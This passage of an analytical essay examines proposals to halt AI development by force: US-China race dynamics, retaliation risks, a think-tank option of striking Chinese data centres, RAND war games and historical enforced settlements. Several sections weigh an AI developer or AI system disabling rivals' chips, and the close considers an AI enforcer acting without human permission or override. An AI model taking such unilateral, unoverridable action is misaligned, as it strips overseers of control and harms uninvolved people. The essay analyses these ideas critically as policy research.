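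Rendall and colleagues argue in their October 2026 paper that AI could make this dilemma unusually severe, because whoever reached superintelligence first might dominate the rest for good. But they don't think China is yet bent on getting there first. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and say China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to win such a race. They cite the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a race almost entirely to people associated with the United States, many in the technology industry. Some of them may believe it, while others benefit because they can use fear of China to argue against regulation.

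They warn that the story could come true. If American leaders keep announcing a race, Chinese leaders may decide they have to join it. The United States could then lose, provoke a war, or win and find that nobody controls the superintelligence. They recommend sharing research on AI safety, as the United States did during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries have a reason to share, because neither gains if the other loses control of an AI.

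Rendall and colleagues treat Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell H200s as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently raced either. The November rule, which came a month after their paper, makes that harder to argue. China's reluctance to take the H200s is better evidence for their view, because a government in a hurry to build superintelligence would be unlikely to delay chips about twice as powerful as Huawei's best. China seems to want a secure supply in ten years' time, even if its laboratories fall behind for now.

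### Whether the race has already begun

Many influential people think the US and China are already racing. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. *Against racing to AGI* recounts that the US government's AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said democracies should reach AGI before authoritarian states do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced officials in Washington, wrote that the free world's survival was at stake. On this view, slowing China down is self-defence, and there is no point worrying that it will provoke China to race, because China is already racing.

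Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who deny that there is a race to AGI yet, say a state is racing if the main reason for its AI policy is to reach AGI before others. Such a state, they say, prioritizes slowing its competitors' AI and avoiding slowing its own. Given those priorities, the export controls look like racing to anyone in Beijing who doubts the official reasons for them, whatever American officials intend.

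People who believe in the race can reply that China's motives matter less than how close its companies are to the frontier. Moonshot and DeepSeek compete for customers and prestige, and their models are a few months behind the best American ones whether or not anyone in the Chinese government has a plan for superintelligence. If ordinary commercial competition can produce a dangerous AI, a Chinese laboratory could still overtake an American one that paused for a year. That is a good reason to doubt that reassuring Beijing would be enough. But further pressure on China could still do harm, because a government that has so far left the frontier mostly to its companies could decide to put state resources behind them.

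## Would the actor be attacked in return?

China answered the American chip controls with export rules on metals, and each side later suspended one of its rules without either using military force. A country whose data centres had just been destroyed would probably retaliate more forcefully. The enforcer also has to survive for a long time. In the worked model, giving up after two years of enforcement instead of 17 cut the delay from 12 years to 3.6. Who would retaliate, and how, depends a great deal on whether the enforcer is a company or a state.

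### A company answers to a government

A company that disabled its rivals' chips would have to deal with its own government first. Police can arrest its executives, courts can freeze its accounts, and officials can take over its data centres, which depend on some country's land and power grid. Only a company whose AI had made it stronger than the state could ignore these powers, and Christiano expects governments to respond strongly to any laboratory that came close to such strength.

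The US government's treatment of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a mild example of how a state reacts when a company claims a veto over how the state uses AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the company wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

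If a company's influence over its own product worries a government that much, the ability to switch off everyone else's computers would presumably worry it far more. But Anthropic had only asked for two conditions on the use of its product and hadn't attacked anyone, and the designation didn't stop it from building AI or selling it to other customers. The courts also disagreed. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A company that destroyed other people's property would face criminal charges and could hardly defend itself by citing free speech.

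The government was also objecting to a limit on its own conduct, whereas some American officials might privately welcome a company's sabotage of Chinese laboratories. Those officials might protect the company, but they might also seize whatever it had used. A government that wants to win the race could then restart American development while keeping everyone else's stopped.

The Chinese government would have to decide whether Washington had ordered the attack. Washington would deny it either way, and might have to prosecute the company to make the denial believable. The threat of Chinese retaliation could therefore deprive the company of any protection it hoped for at home.

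### When states attack each other over AI

No police force has authority over a state, so the danger to it comes from other states. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND have studied when fear of a rival's AI might lead to war. Their work covers preventive attack rather than retaliation, but it helps predict who would carry out an intervention and whether anyone would then attack the winner. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes their four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

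- The first is how the balance of power is expected to shift. A large, fast and lasting shift creates the most pressure to attack. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the state that is behind has time to catch up.
- The second is how well the available preventive strategies would work. An attack that stops a programme is more tempting than one that merely annoys its owners, so AI that depends on a few vulnerable sites invites attack more than AI that runs in many protected ones.
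- The third is what each strategy would cost. Between nuclear powers, the worst possible cost of open force is national destruction. Sabotage may be cheaper if it doesn't escalate.
- The fourth is whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Conflict here includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger, so leaders might attack a country that they never expect to invade them.

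*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies these variables to three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This may be because a state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to risk war over a forecast. If so, the most likely actor is a state that has just developed AGI first and wants to stop others from catching up.

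An enforcer that destroyed a rival's AI and kept its own would cause the shift in power that the rival feared, and would remove most doubt about whether conflict was coming. The rival might then attack, even if it had no interest in revenge, because waiting looked worse. The enforcer's new strength might still deter it, but only if the AI really does make the enforcer much stronger. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI's first-mover advantages in war are smaller than people tend to assume, because rival armed forces adapt and major wars are hard to win decisively. If so, the enforcer would be less tempted to attack first, and more exposed to retaliation if it did.

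### Leaders who believe in AGI are more dangerous

Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. The decision depends on what leaders believe, even if they are wrong. A president who wrongly expects a rival to have AGI next month may attack. An attack is unlikely if the president thinks AGI is a marketing term, even if that is a mistake.

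Chinese leaders may currently lean towards scepticism. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can grow into superintelligence. He also expects China to watch American AI closely and American security to be too weak to prevent it, so Chinese leaders could quickly become less sceptical if the models kept improving.

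Clark concludes from this that keeping policymakers ignorant about powerful AI seems crazy, but informing them may make war more likely. The demonstrations that Critch hopes will win over regulators could also persuade a defence minister that the country has six months left to stop a rival. Stressing that nobody can control the system might be safer, since a leader who believes that has less reason to fear a rival's monopoly. But that leader could still consider attacking the rival's project for the reason Yudkowsky gives.

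RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract that an Argentine defence faculty republished, says uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure on leaders to act especially strong, or might discourage them from taking great risks while it is unclear how large and how near the danger is.

### A proposal to consider striking Chinese data centres

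In late August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on these choices by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He recommends a war game to work out when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. He says the government should consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, including strikes before China has AGI.

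Stokes also warns against the last of these. In a passage translated in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French news article, he calls it the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. In his report, he also argues that AGI wouldn't automatically make either country dominant, because a country would first have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. He adds that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. If both points are right, a president who attacked would risk war to stop something that might not give China a decisive advantage, without knowing whether the attack was too early or too late.

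The reaction was quick. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that attacking data centres over what they might be used for would be extremely reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, wrote that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war. According to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, Hu wanted China to respond by attacking American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and the United States itself.

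Hu doesn't speak for the Chinese government, and said he wanted to make the consequences of an attack look so severe that nobody would try it. People who threaten retaliation to deter an attack have good reason to exaggerate. Still, a government that let foreigners bomb its territory without retaliating would look weak at home, and China has nuclear weapons to back up its retaliation. 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language news site, concedes that a think tank's report is not American policy but says it still poisons the atmosphere. The American and Chinese governments were then preparing for their first formal talks on AI safety.

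The proposal's purpose also differs from that of a pivotal act. Stokes wants to stop China from getting AGI first, and American AI development would continue. This would do little about the danger that worries Yudkowsky. In the worked model, destroying all of China's AI compute, roughly 5–8% of the world's total, would delay the point at which *somebody* could build a dangerous AI by about a month at most, if growth elsewhere were unchanged (ln(1/0.92) / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.09 years). If China retaliated by destroying half of the remaining compute, that would add about nine months, so most of the delay would come from the retaliation. The model also leaves out how a war would affect everyone's caution. Two countries at war would probably direct their remaining chips to military work and stop sharing safety knowledge.

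### Whether secrecy prevents retaliation

Covert sabotage looks like a way to avoid retaliation. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The history of attacks on nuclear programmes gives this some support, since Syria did not retaliate for a strike that Israel didn't admit to.

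But an attack can stay secret either because the victim doesn't know who did it, or because the victim knows and finds it convenient to say nothing. Syria's silence fits the second explanation better, since Syria was denying that it had a reactor. A government that has boasted about its national AI programme couldn't easily pretend that nothing had happened, especially if thousands of companies used the same data centres.

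When the victim really doesn't know who attacked it, how much that uncertainty protects the attacker depends on the kind of retaliation the victim is considering. Suppose the victim thinks there is a probability *q* that it has identified the right party. Hitting the right party gains it *B*, mainly by discouraging another attack, and hitting an innocent party does it harm *C*. Retaliation is worthwhile when *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which means *q* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a mistaken missile strike would harm the victim nine times as much as a correct one would benefit it, the victim needs to be more than 90% sure. If a mistaken cyberattack would harm it only as much as a correct one would benefit it, it needs to be only more than 50% sure. Doubt should therefore be more likely to prevent a war than an act of counter-sabotage.

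The protection also weakens with each attack. The saboteur in the worked model needed about eight successful attacks to gain a few years. If each attack had an independent 20% chance of exposing the saboteur, the chance of staying hidden through all eight would be about 17% (0.8⁸). Eight similar disasters would also be hard to pass off as accidents. A single exposure could bring retaliation for the whole series, and the victim's grievance against an unknown enemy would have been building for years.

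### What officials do when they don't know who attacked

RAND has run exercises in which Americans had to respond to a cyberattack before they knew who was behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario, each with different players, held over two months from the spring of 2025. The 50 players took the parts of the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

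In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported around the world. The players discussed who might be responsible and what to recommend. In the second turn, a week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were behind the attack and were still spreading.

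The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war, and move quickly to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

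The players saw these responses as incompatible. A government that has begun mobilising against China can't easily ask China for help with a runaway AI soon afterwards. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Players in every run also wanted a better way to identify attackers quickly.

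If real officials behaved like this, a covert attack on AI development could direct suspicion at somebody else and so protect the attacker. If a small group sabotaged several Chinese laboratories and Beijing blamed Washington, the group would escape, at least for a while, and the United States would suffer the retaliation. Published proposals like Stokes's make this mistake more likely, because once an American think tank has discussed sabotaging Chinese AI, any unexplained failure in a Chinese laboratory will look like American sabotage.

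The mistake could also hide a real loss of control over an AI. A laboratory whose own AI had damaged its systems might blame a foreign state, and its government might prepare for war instead of warning everyone else about the AI. For people whose main fear is uncontrolled AI, that is a strong argument against making unexplained sabotage common.

Uncertainty does not always make people careful. The players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses, including disruptive preventive action. They also worried that other states might take advantage while the United States was distracted. An enforcer that suffered a serious cyberattack in return would face the same risk from countries that had nothing to do with the original dispute.

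These were four short games about an attack that killed Americans. Sabotage that ruined a training run and hurt nobody would cause less anger. Smith and colleagues don't report how many players held each view. Every player was advising an American president, and Chinese officials might weigh the same doubts differently.

### Data centres as targets of retaliation

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. Trump had cited Iran's nuclear programme as one justification for the war, so this is a case of a state striking computing sites after others used force to keep it from a dangerous technology.

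The retaliation hit a private company's property in two countries that had not launched the war. An enforcer's home territory may be well defended, but its companies own buildings around the world, and the governments that host them face the risk of attack. A Gulf state that had hoped to become a centre for AI might reasonably ask Washington to stop whatever was provoking the attacks. The attacks also harm customers, since a cloud data centre may serve banks and hospitals as well as AI developers.

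The strikes also count against the idea that data centres are too civilian to attack. That makes MAIM's threats a little more believable, though Iran was already at war and had much less to lose than a government at peace. The strikes don't show that such attacks can stop AI development, because Amazon has many other sites. They also didn't end American pressure on Iran.

Burdette and Demelash, as Clark reports, recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient so that attacking it achieves less, and so do Frelinger and Mueller. A state planning to block other people's AI would want the same protection for its own. But from the outside, preparations to survive retaliation look much like preparations to attack first, and a rival that noticed them might act before they were finished.

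### When retaliation ends enforcement

Retaliation can undo an intervention only by stopping the enforcer, because it doesn't restore the destroyed chips. In the worked example, 90% of compute is destroyed and growth is held to 1.5x a year for as long as enforcement lasts. The resulting delay is about 2.5 years, plus 0.56 years for each year of enforcement. The first 2.5 years come from the destruction, so faster rebuilding could shorten them but retaliation can't. The rest of the delay depends on how long the enforcer can continue despite retaliation.

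A company that tried to block AI development would probably lose early. Its own government could end the enforcement in an afternoon by arresting a few people and posting guards at the data centres, unless the company had become too powerful to arrest. A state facing a weak opponent is in a much better position. Iran could make American pressure more expensive, for Amazon among others, but it couldn't make the United States stop. China, by contrast, can threaten losses that no American president would accept for the sake of a block on AI. It can also apply lesser pressure for years, for instance by restricting rare earths again.

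Most retaliation would probably be of this slower kind, with lost trade, damaged companies, nervous allies and occasional cyberattacks. None of these would necessarily end enforcement by itself, but each would give people at home a reason to argue for giving up. If that pressure had a 10% chance of ending enforcement each year, enforcement would last an average of about eight of the example's 17 years, and the expected delay would fall from 12 years to about seven.

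An enforcer would need to keep the yearly risk of the block ending to about 4% to have an even chance of lasting 17 years. For the thirty years that Yudkowsky thought safe superhuman AI might take, the limit is a little over 2%. The United States will hold seven or eight presidential elections in those thirty years, and the block would end if any winner decided it was no longer worth the trouble.

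## Settlements imposed by force: which ones held

Elections don't always end costly enforcement. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade ran for sixty years under both main parties. By contrast, the Allies disarmed Germany after the First World War but stopped enforcing the disarmament within about fifteen years. The occupations of Japan and West Germany after 1945 ended within ten years, yet neither country has attacked its former enemies since.

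Four things might explain the differences: how completely the enforcer overpowered the losers, how long it kept up the force, whether the losers gained anything by complying, and whether the enforcer also accepted limits. Three cases are too few to separate four causes, so they are evidence of how each one can work but not of how much it matters.

### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army from more than five million men to 100,000. It also barred Germany from making military aircraft, tanks, heavy artillery, submarines and chemical weapons, as the historian Ian Ona Johnson recounts in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* (2024). But the Allies had stopped fighting without conquering Germany. They occupied the Rhineland, in the west, and elsewhere relied on the German government to disarm the country while they watched.

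Their inspectors had sweeping powers on paper. The treaty articles in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* let them go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, much as inspectors could in Iraq after 1991. Germany also had to pay their costs, about 29 million gold marks. By 1924 they had inspected nearly 7,000 factories, according to *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study by Burns and Urquidi (1968) for the U.S. arms control agency.

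Inspectors who found a violation could only report it to their governments, which disagreed about what it meant. In 1920 the British and Italian prime ministers thought the Germans were trying to comply but couldn't, while the French prime minister thought they were lying. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, over unpaid reparations. The Germans stopped cooperating, and inspections all but ceased for nearly two years, so the Allies could no longer monitor what they were trying to control. The same happened to the states that bombed Iran a century later. When inspectors returned in 1924, they made almost 800 visits and found most of the old violations uncorrected, along with many new ones. The Allies still withdrew the last inspectors in January 1927, largely because Britain was impatient to finish.

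The German army meanwhile did much of its forbidden work abroad. Between 1922 and 1933 it cooperated secretly with the Soviet Union, training Soviet officers in return for four hidden bases there, according to War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*. German engineers also designed submarines in the Netherlands and tested prototypes in Spain and Finland.

Measured in weapons, these evasions achieved little. In 1927 the army's commander told the German cabinet that its secret stocks included 350,000 rifles and 12,000 machine guns, but only enough ammunition for a single day's battle. In 1931 the army had ten tanks. Burns and Urquidi conclude that the evasions did not significantly increase Germany's strength before Hitler took power. However, the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance* reports Johnson's argument that Germany could build thousands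 of advanced tanks and aircraft in the following six years only because of the Soviet partnership. Both can be right, because the secret work produced designs and trained people that became valuable once a government was willing to spend heavily on them. Counting tanks in 1931 would have missed this, just as counting chips today could miss a better algorithm.

### Why nobody stopped Hitler's rearmament

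The Allies knew about Germany's violations. In August 1933 France sent Britain a dossier on them, and the British War Office agreed with about 90% of it. But the Foreign Office was hoping for a general disarmament treaty, so it avoided answering for months. It then warned that taking the matter to the League of Nations would bring Britain and France into direct conflict. France seems to have dropped the idea.

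Hitler was still cautious, because Germany was waiting to get back the Saar, a coal-mining region that France might have seized if provoked. Germany recovered it on 1 March 1935. Eight days later Hitler announced that Germany had an air force, and a week after that he brought back conscription and set a target of 550,000 men. The U.S. State Department's *Naval clauses* records that in June Britain agreed to let Germany have a navy 35% as large as its own. The hope of regaining territory had encouraged some compliance, but only until Germany regained it.

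The enforcers had also failed to limit their own arms. In 1919 the Allies told Germany that its disarmament would help to bring about everyone else's, and promised to open negotiations immediately, but the world disarmament conference didn't meet until 1932. In 1929 France had more than 350,000 soldiers in Europe, while Germany was still allowed only 100,000. Burns and Urquidi think the broken promise gave Germans a strong moral argument and prepared people in Britain and America to accept the end of the limits on Germany. Legitimacy therefore mattered among the enforcers as well as among the Germans, because the British officials who would have had to act in 1933 were no longer sure they were in the right.

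Germany didn't step up its evasions when the inspectors left in 1927, partly because many Germans approved of disarmament and partly because the government still feared sanctions. The cap on the army's size lasted about fourteen years, until Hitler began to expand the army rapidly in 1934. That would be long enough for someone who wants to delay superintelligence by ten years but not for someone who thinks alignment needs thirty.

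### Germany and Japan after 1945

In 1945 the Allies occupied all of Germany and Japan and abolished their armed forces. Both countries had formally surrendered, which gave their officials some justification for obeying the occupiers. In Japan the emperor told the population to accept defeat, and the Americans governed mostly through Japanese ministries.

The Western Allies then gave power back. Japan had a new constitution in 1947 and regained its sovereignty in 1952. West Germany elected a parliament in 1949 and became largely sovereign in 1955. The United States gave both countries aid while they rebuilt and protected them against the Soviet Union afterwards. People who had obeyed because they had no choice now had good reasons to want the arrangement to continue, and a generation later many of them regarded it as their own.

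*Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* (Downes and Monten, 2013) attributes part of the success in West Germany and Japan to the industrial economies and low ethnic division that both countries already had. *An Occupation with Democratization* (Mathewson, 2013) compares Germany after each world war with Japan and Korea, and looks for an explanation in outside threats and in relations between the occupiers and the new government. The Soviet threat gave West Germans a reason to want American troops nearby, while Germans in the 1920s had no such reason to want French troops.

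The victors also gave up their strictest demand, a ban on armed forces, after about a decade. Japan had armed forces again by 1954, and West Germany had an army from 1955, inside NATO. The peace has been very durable, and a narrower set of limits lasted, including West Germany's promise not to make nuclear weapons. An AI enforcer could similarly let former rivals resume advanced work after ten years, under shared supervision. That would be reasonable if researchers had learned by then how to build superintelligence safely. If they hadn't, the enforcer would have won its rivals over by allowing the work it had set out to prevent.

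East Germany is a useful comparison because it was part of the same defeated country but had a different occupier. The Soviet Union kept several hundred thousand soldiers there and used tanks to put down an uprising in 1953. The East German government never won the consent of most of its people, yet it lasted forty years. It fell in 1989, within months of it becoming clear that Moscow would no longer send troops to save it.

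### Britain's war on the slave trade

British ships carried about half of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805. Parliament banned the trade for British subjects in 1807, and Britain spent the next sixty years trying to make other countries stop. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Kaufmann and Pape call this campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that the campaign killed about 5,000 British people, mainly through disease, and cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year.

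Only 0.05% of national income went on suppression itself, meaning the navy, diplomacy and courts. The rest was the cost of giving up slavery and the slave trade while competitors continued, including lost trade, more expensive sugar and compensation for slave owners. Britain therefore paid about 35 times as much to limit itself as to enforce the limit on others. The larger figure depends on a guess about how Britain's sugar colonies would have done with slave labour, but that guess would have to be badly wrong to close the gap.

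Even this sacrifice didn't convince other powers that Britain was sincere. Many people in France and the United States thought the patrols were a cover for controlling the seas. France let the British navy search its ships from 1831, but public anger forced Britain to suspend the agreement in 1845. Britain also claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, and backed down when the United States objected fiercely.

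These exceptions undermined the whole campaign, because a slave trader stopped under one flag could switch to another. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), British patrols used over 14% of the navy's fleet at the peak, seized some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But slave ships still carried an average of 525,000 people a decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. The number freed over the whole campaign equals only about 7% of the 2.1 million shipped in those four decades alone.

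Britain treated weaker countries more harshly. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. Parliament did the same to Brazil in 1845. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil moved to enforce a ban. Brazil was by then the largest market for slaves, so this achieved far more than decades of chasing ships at sea. Cuba, the last big importer, banned the trade in 1867, also under British pressure.

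Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the slave trade, and French and American decisions with the rest. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) puts more weight on diplomacy, and describes a network of treaties and a growing international consensus against slavery from the mid-1840s. The consensus can't have been enough by itself, because slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 a year in the late 1840s, when Britain cut its duties on slave-grown sugar. But changed opinion probably explains why the trade did not return after Britain disbanded its West Africa squadron in 1869. Cuba and Brazil abolished slavery in the 1880s, which removed the remaining buyers.

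The campaign lasted partly because it had strong support at home. Protestants outside the Church of England saw slavery as one of the sins for which God would punish the country, and they often held the balance of power between the parties. When critics tried to withdraw the African squadron in 1850, Parliament voted them down. An elected government can pay for enforcement over several generations if enough voters think their own country's moral health depends on it.

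### What kept each settlement going

| Settlement | How complete was the force? | How long did it continue? | What did the losers gain? | Did the enforcer limit itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany after 1919 | Partial occupation | Inspections until 1927, no serious enforcement later | Early troop withdrawals and the Saar | It promised to, but mostly didn't |
| West Germany and Japan after 1945 | Total | Occupations of 7–10 years, then alliance | Self-government, aid and protection | It kept its own weapons but gave back power |
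| East Germany | Total | About 40 years | Little that most people wanted | No |
| Atlantic slave trade | Strong against weak states, weak against strong ones | 60 years | Some bribes, otherwise little | Yes, at great cost |

The Soviet Union held East Germany by force for four decades without much acceptance, so the claim that only accepted limits last is too strong. The settlement lasted as long as Moscow was willing to sustain it and collapsed when Moscow stopped. Acceptance made the other settlements easier to maintain. The United States didn't need to police West German politics in 1970, and nobody has to patrol the Atlantic for slave ships today.

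Self-restraint seems to matter less than one might expect. Britain bound itself and still met decades of resistance, while the United States kept its nuclear weapons and won over both former enemies by giving them things they wanted. Breaking a promise of restraint may be worse than never making one, as the Allies found with Germany.

### A check against more cases

Political scientists have studied imposed settlements on a larger scale through cases of foreign-imposed regime change, in which one government removes the leader of another state that stays formally independent. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten collected 107 examples going back to 1816 (Peceny 2014, *Article Review 26*). Their statistical tests cover seventy from the twentieth century (Monten and Downes, summary of *Forced to Be Free?*).

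Governments tend to intervene in countries that are already in trouble, so Downes and Monten compared each target with similar countries where nobody had intervened. On average, the targets became little more democratic than those countries. Removing a leader but leaving the rest of the regime in place helped least. Building new institutions, for instance by holding elections, helped only where a country was already fairly rich and homogeneous or had been democratic before.

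Peceny finds the study persuasive but notes that its definition leaves out many cases, such as the foreign military intervention that led to the Dayton peace agreement in Bosnia. The link between institution-building and democracy was strong in the full set of 6,618 observations. In the matched comparison it was significant only at the 10% level, meaning a result this strong would appear up to one time in ten if there were no real effect. A somewhat different list of cases could change the conclusion.

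An AI enforcer would want obedience to one rule and no retaliation, not democracy. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2023) is therefore more relevant. Downes finds that imposed regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, and does not reduce the likelihood of conflict between the intervener and the target. More than 40% of the targets had a civil war within ten years, according to an earlier Downes article excerpted in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. Many of these countries were already unstable, so the figure by itself is weak evidence that regime change caused the wars.

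According to Downes and Monten, weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow but the hardest to turn into democracies. Countries with advanced AI industries pose the opposite problem. China, for example, has the schools, factories and working ministries that helped reconstruction in Japan, but nobody can occupy it.

### What a small group of AI developers would lack

A company that had just disabled the world's chips with its AI would have neither the millions of occupying soldiers nor the signed surrender that the victors of 1945 had. No figure like Japan's emperor would tell Chinese or American officials to cooperate with the company, and most of them would regard obeying it as treason. It also couldn't return self-government to the countries it had attacked, because it would never have governed them.

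The company also couldn't easily offer protection. West Germans accepted American troops because they feared Soviet ones more. The company might claim to be protecting everyone from uncontrolled superintelligence, but people who didn't already fear that would see the company as the main threat.

The company's best asset would be the AI itself. If the system could cure diseases or make energy much cheaper, the company could share those benefits with the countries it had stopped, and give them more than the Allies offered Germany in the 1920s. But those countries would have to accept medicines and machines designed by the system that had just attacked them. The company also couldn't give up advanced AI the way Britain gave up the slave trade, because it would need that AI to enforce the ban. And it would have no voters to keep the effort going if its staff became discouraged or divided.

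A government has more to offer. The United States could provide trade, aid and alliances, and many countries might accept them. But China would be too strong for it to search, as the United States was for Britain in 1841. That one exception was enough to keep the slave trade going, and a single unrestrained AI programme could build a superintelligence.

### Whether cheap enforcement could replace consent

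Hurd argued that coercion without acceptance takes a lot of resources because somebody has to keep watching and punishing. Advanced AI might change that. An AI system could go through satellite images, electricity records, chip sales and messages from every country at once, and robots could disable a hidden data centre without risking soldiers' lives. If coercing an unwilling world took few resources, an enforcer might be able to do it indefinitely.

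But enforcement would have to work extremely well. In the earlier example, ten developers each had a 2% chance per year of evading a ban. Stopping four out of five attempts would reduce the risk about as much as winning over eight of the developers, but someone would still probably get through within thirty years. To have a 90% chance of preventing that with all ten still unwilling, the enforcer would have to stop about 98% of attempts (0.9^(1/300) ≈ 0.99965, or a yearly risk of 0.035% each). An AI that could outthink every opponent might manage this, but nobody yet knows how to trust such an AI.

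Better surveillance alone wouldn't have saved the Versailles settlement. Germany paid for the inspectors, who along with the intelligence services found most of the important violations, but the Allies still did nothing when it mattered. If an AI only reported violations, a future government would be in the same position as the Foreign Office in 1933. It would have an accurate dossier but also reasons to put off reading it.

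An AI that acted without waiting for permission would remove that weakness, but nobody could stop it from destroying a hospital's computers by mistake. If the people in charge could overrule it, opponents would pressure them. If they gave up that power, they couldn't relax the ban when it was no longer needed or correct it if it had been a mistake from the start. East Germans got their freedom partly because holding them down had become too expensive for Moscow, and people living under enforcement that cost almost nothing could not count on it becoming too expensive to continue.
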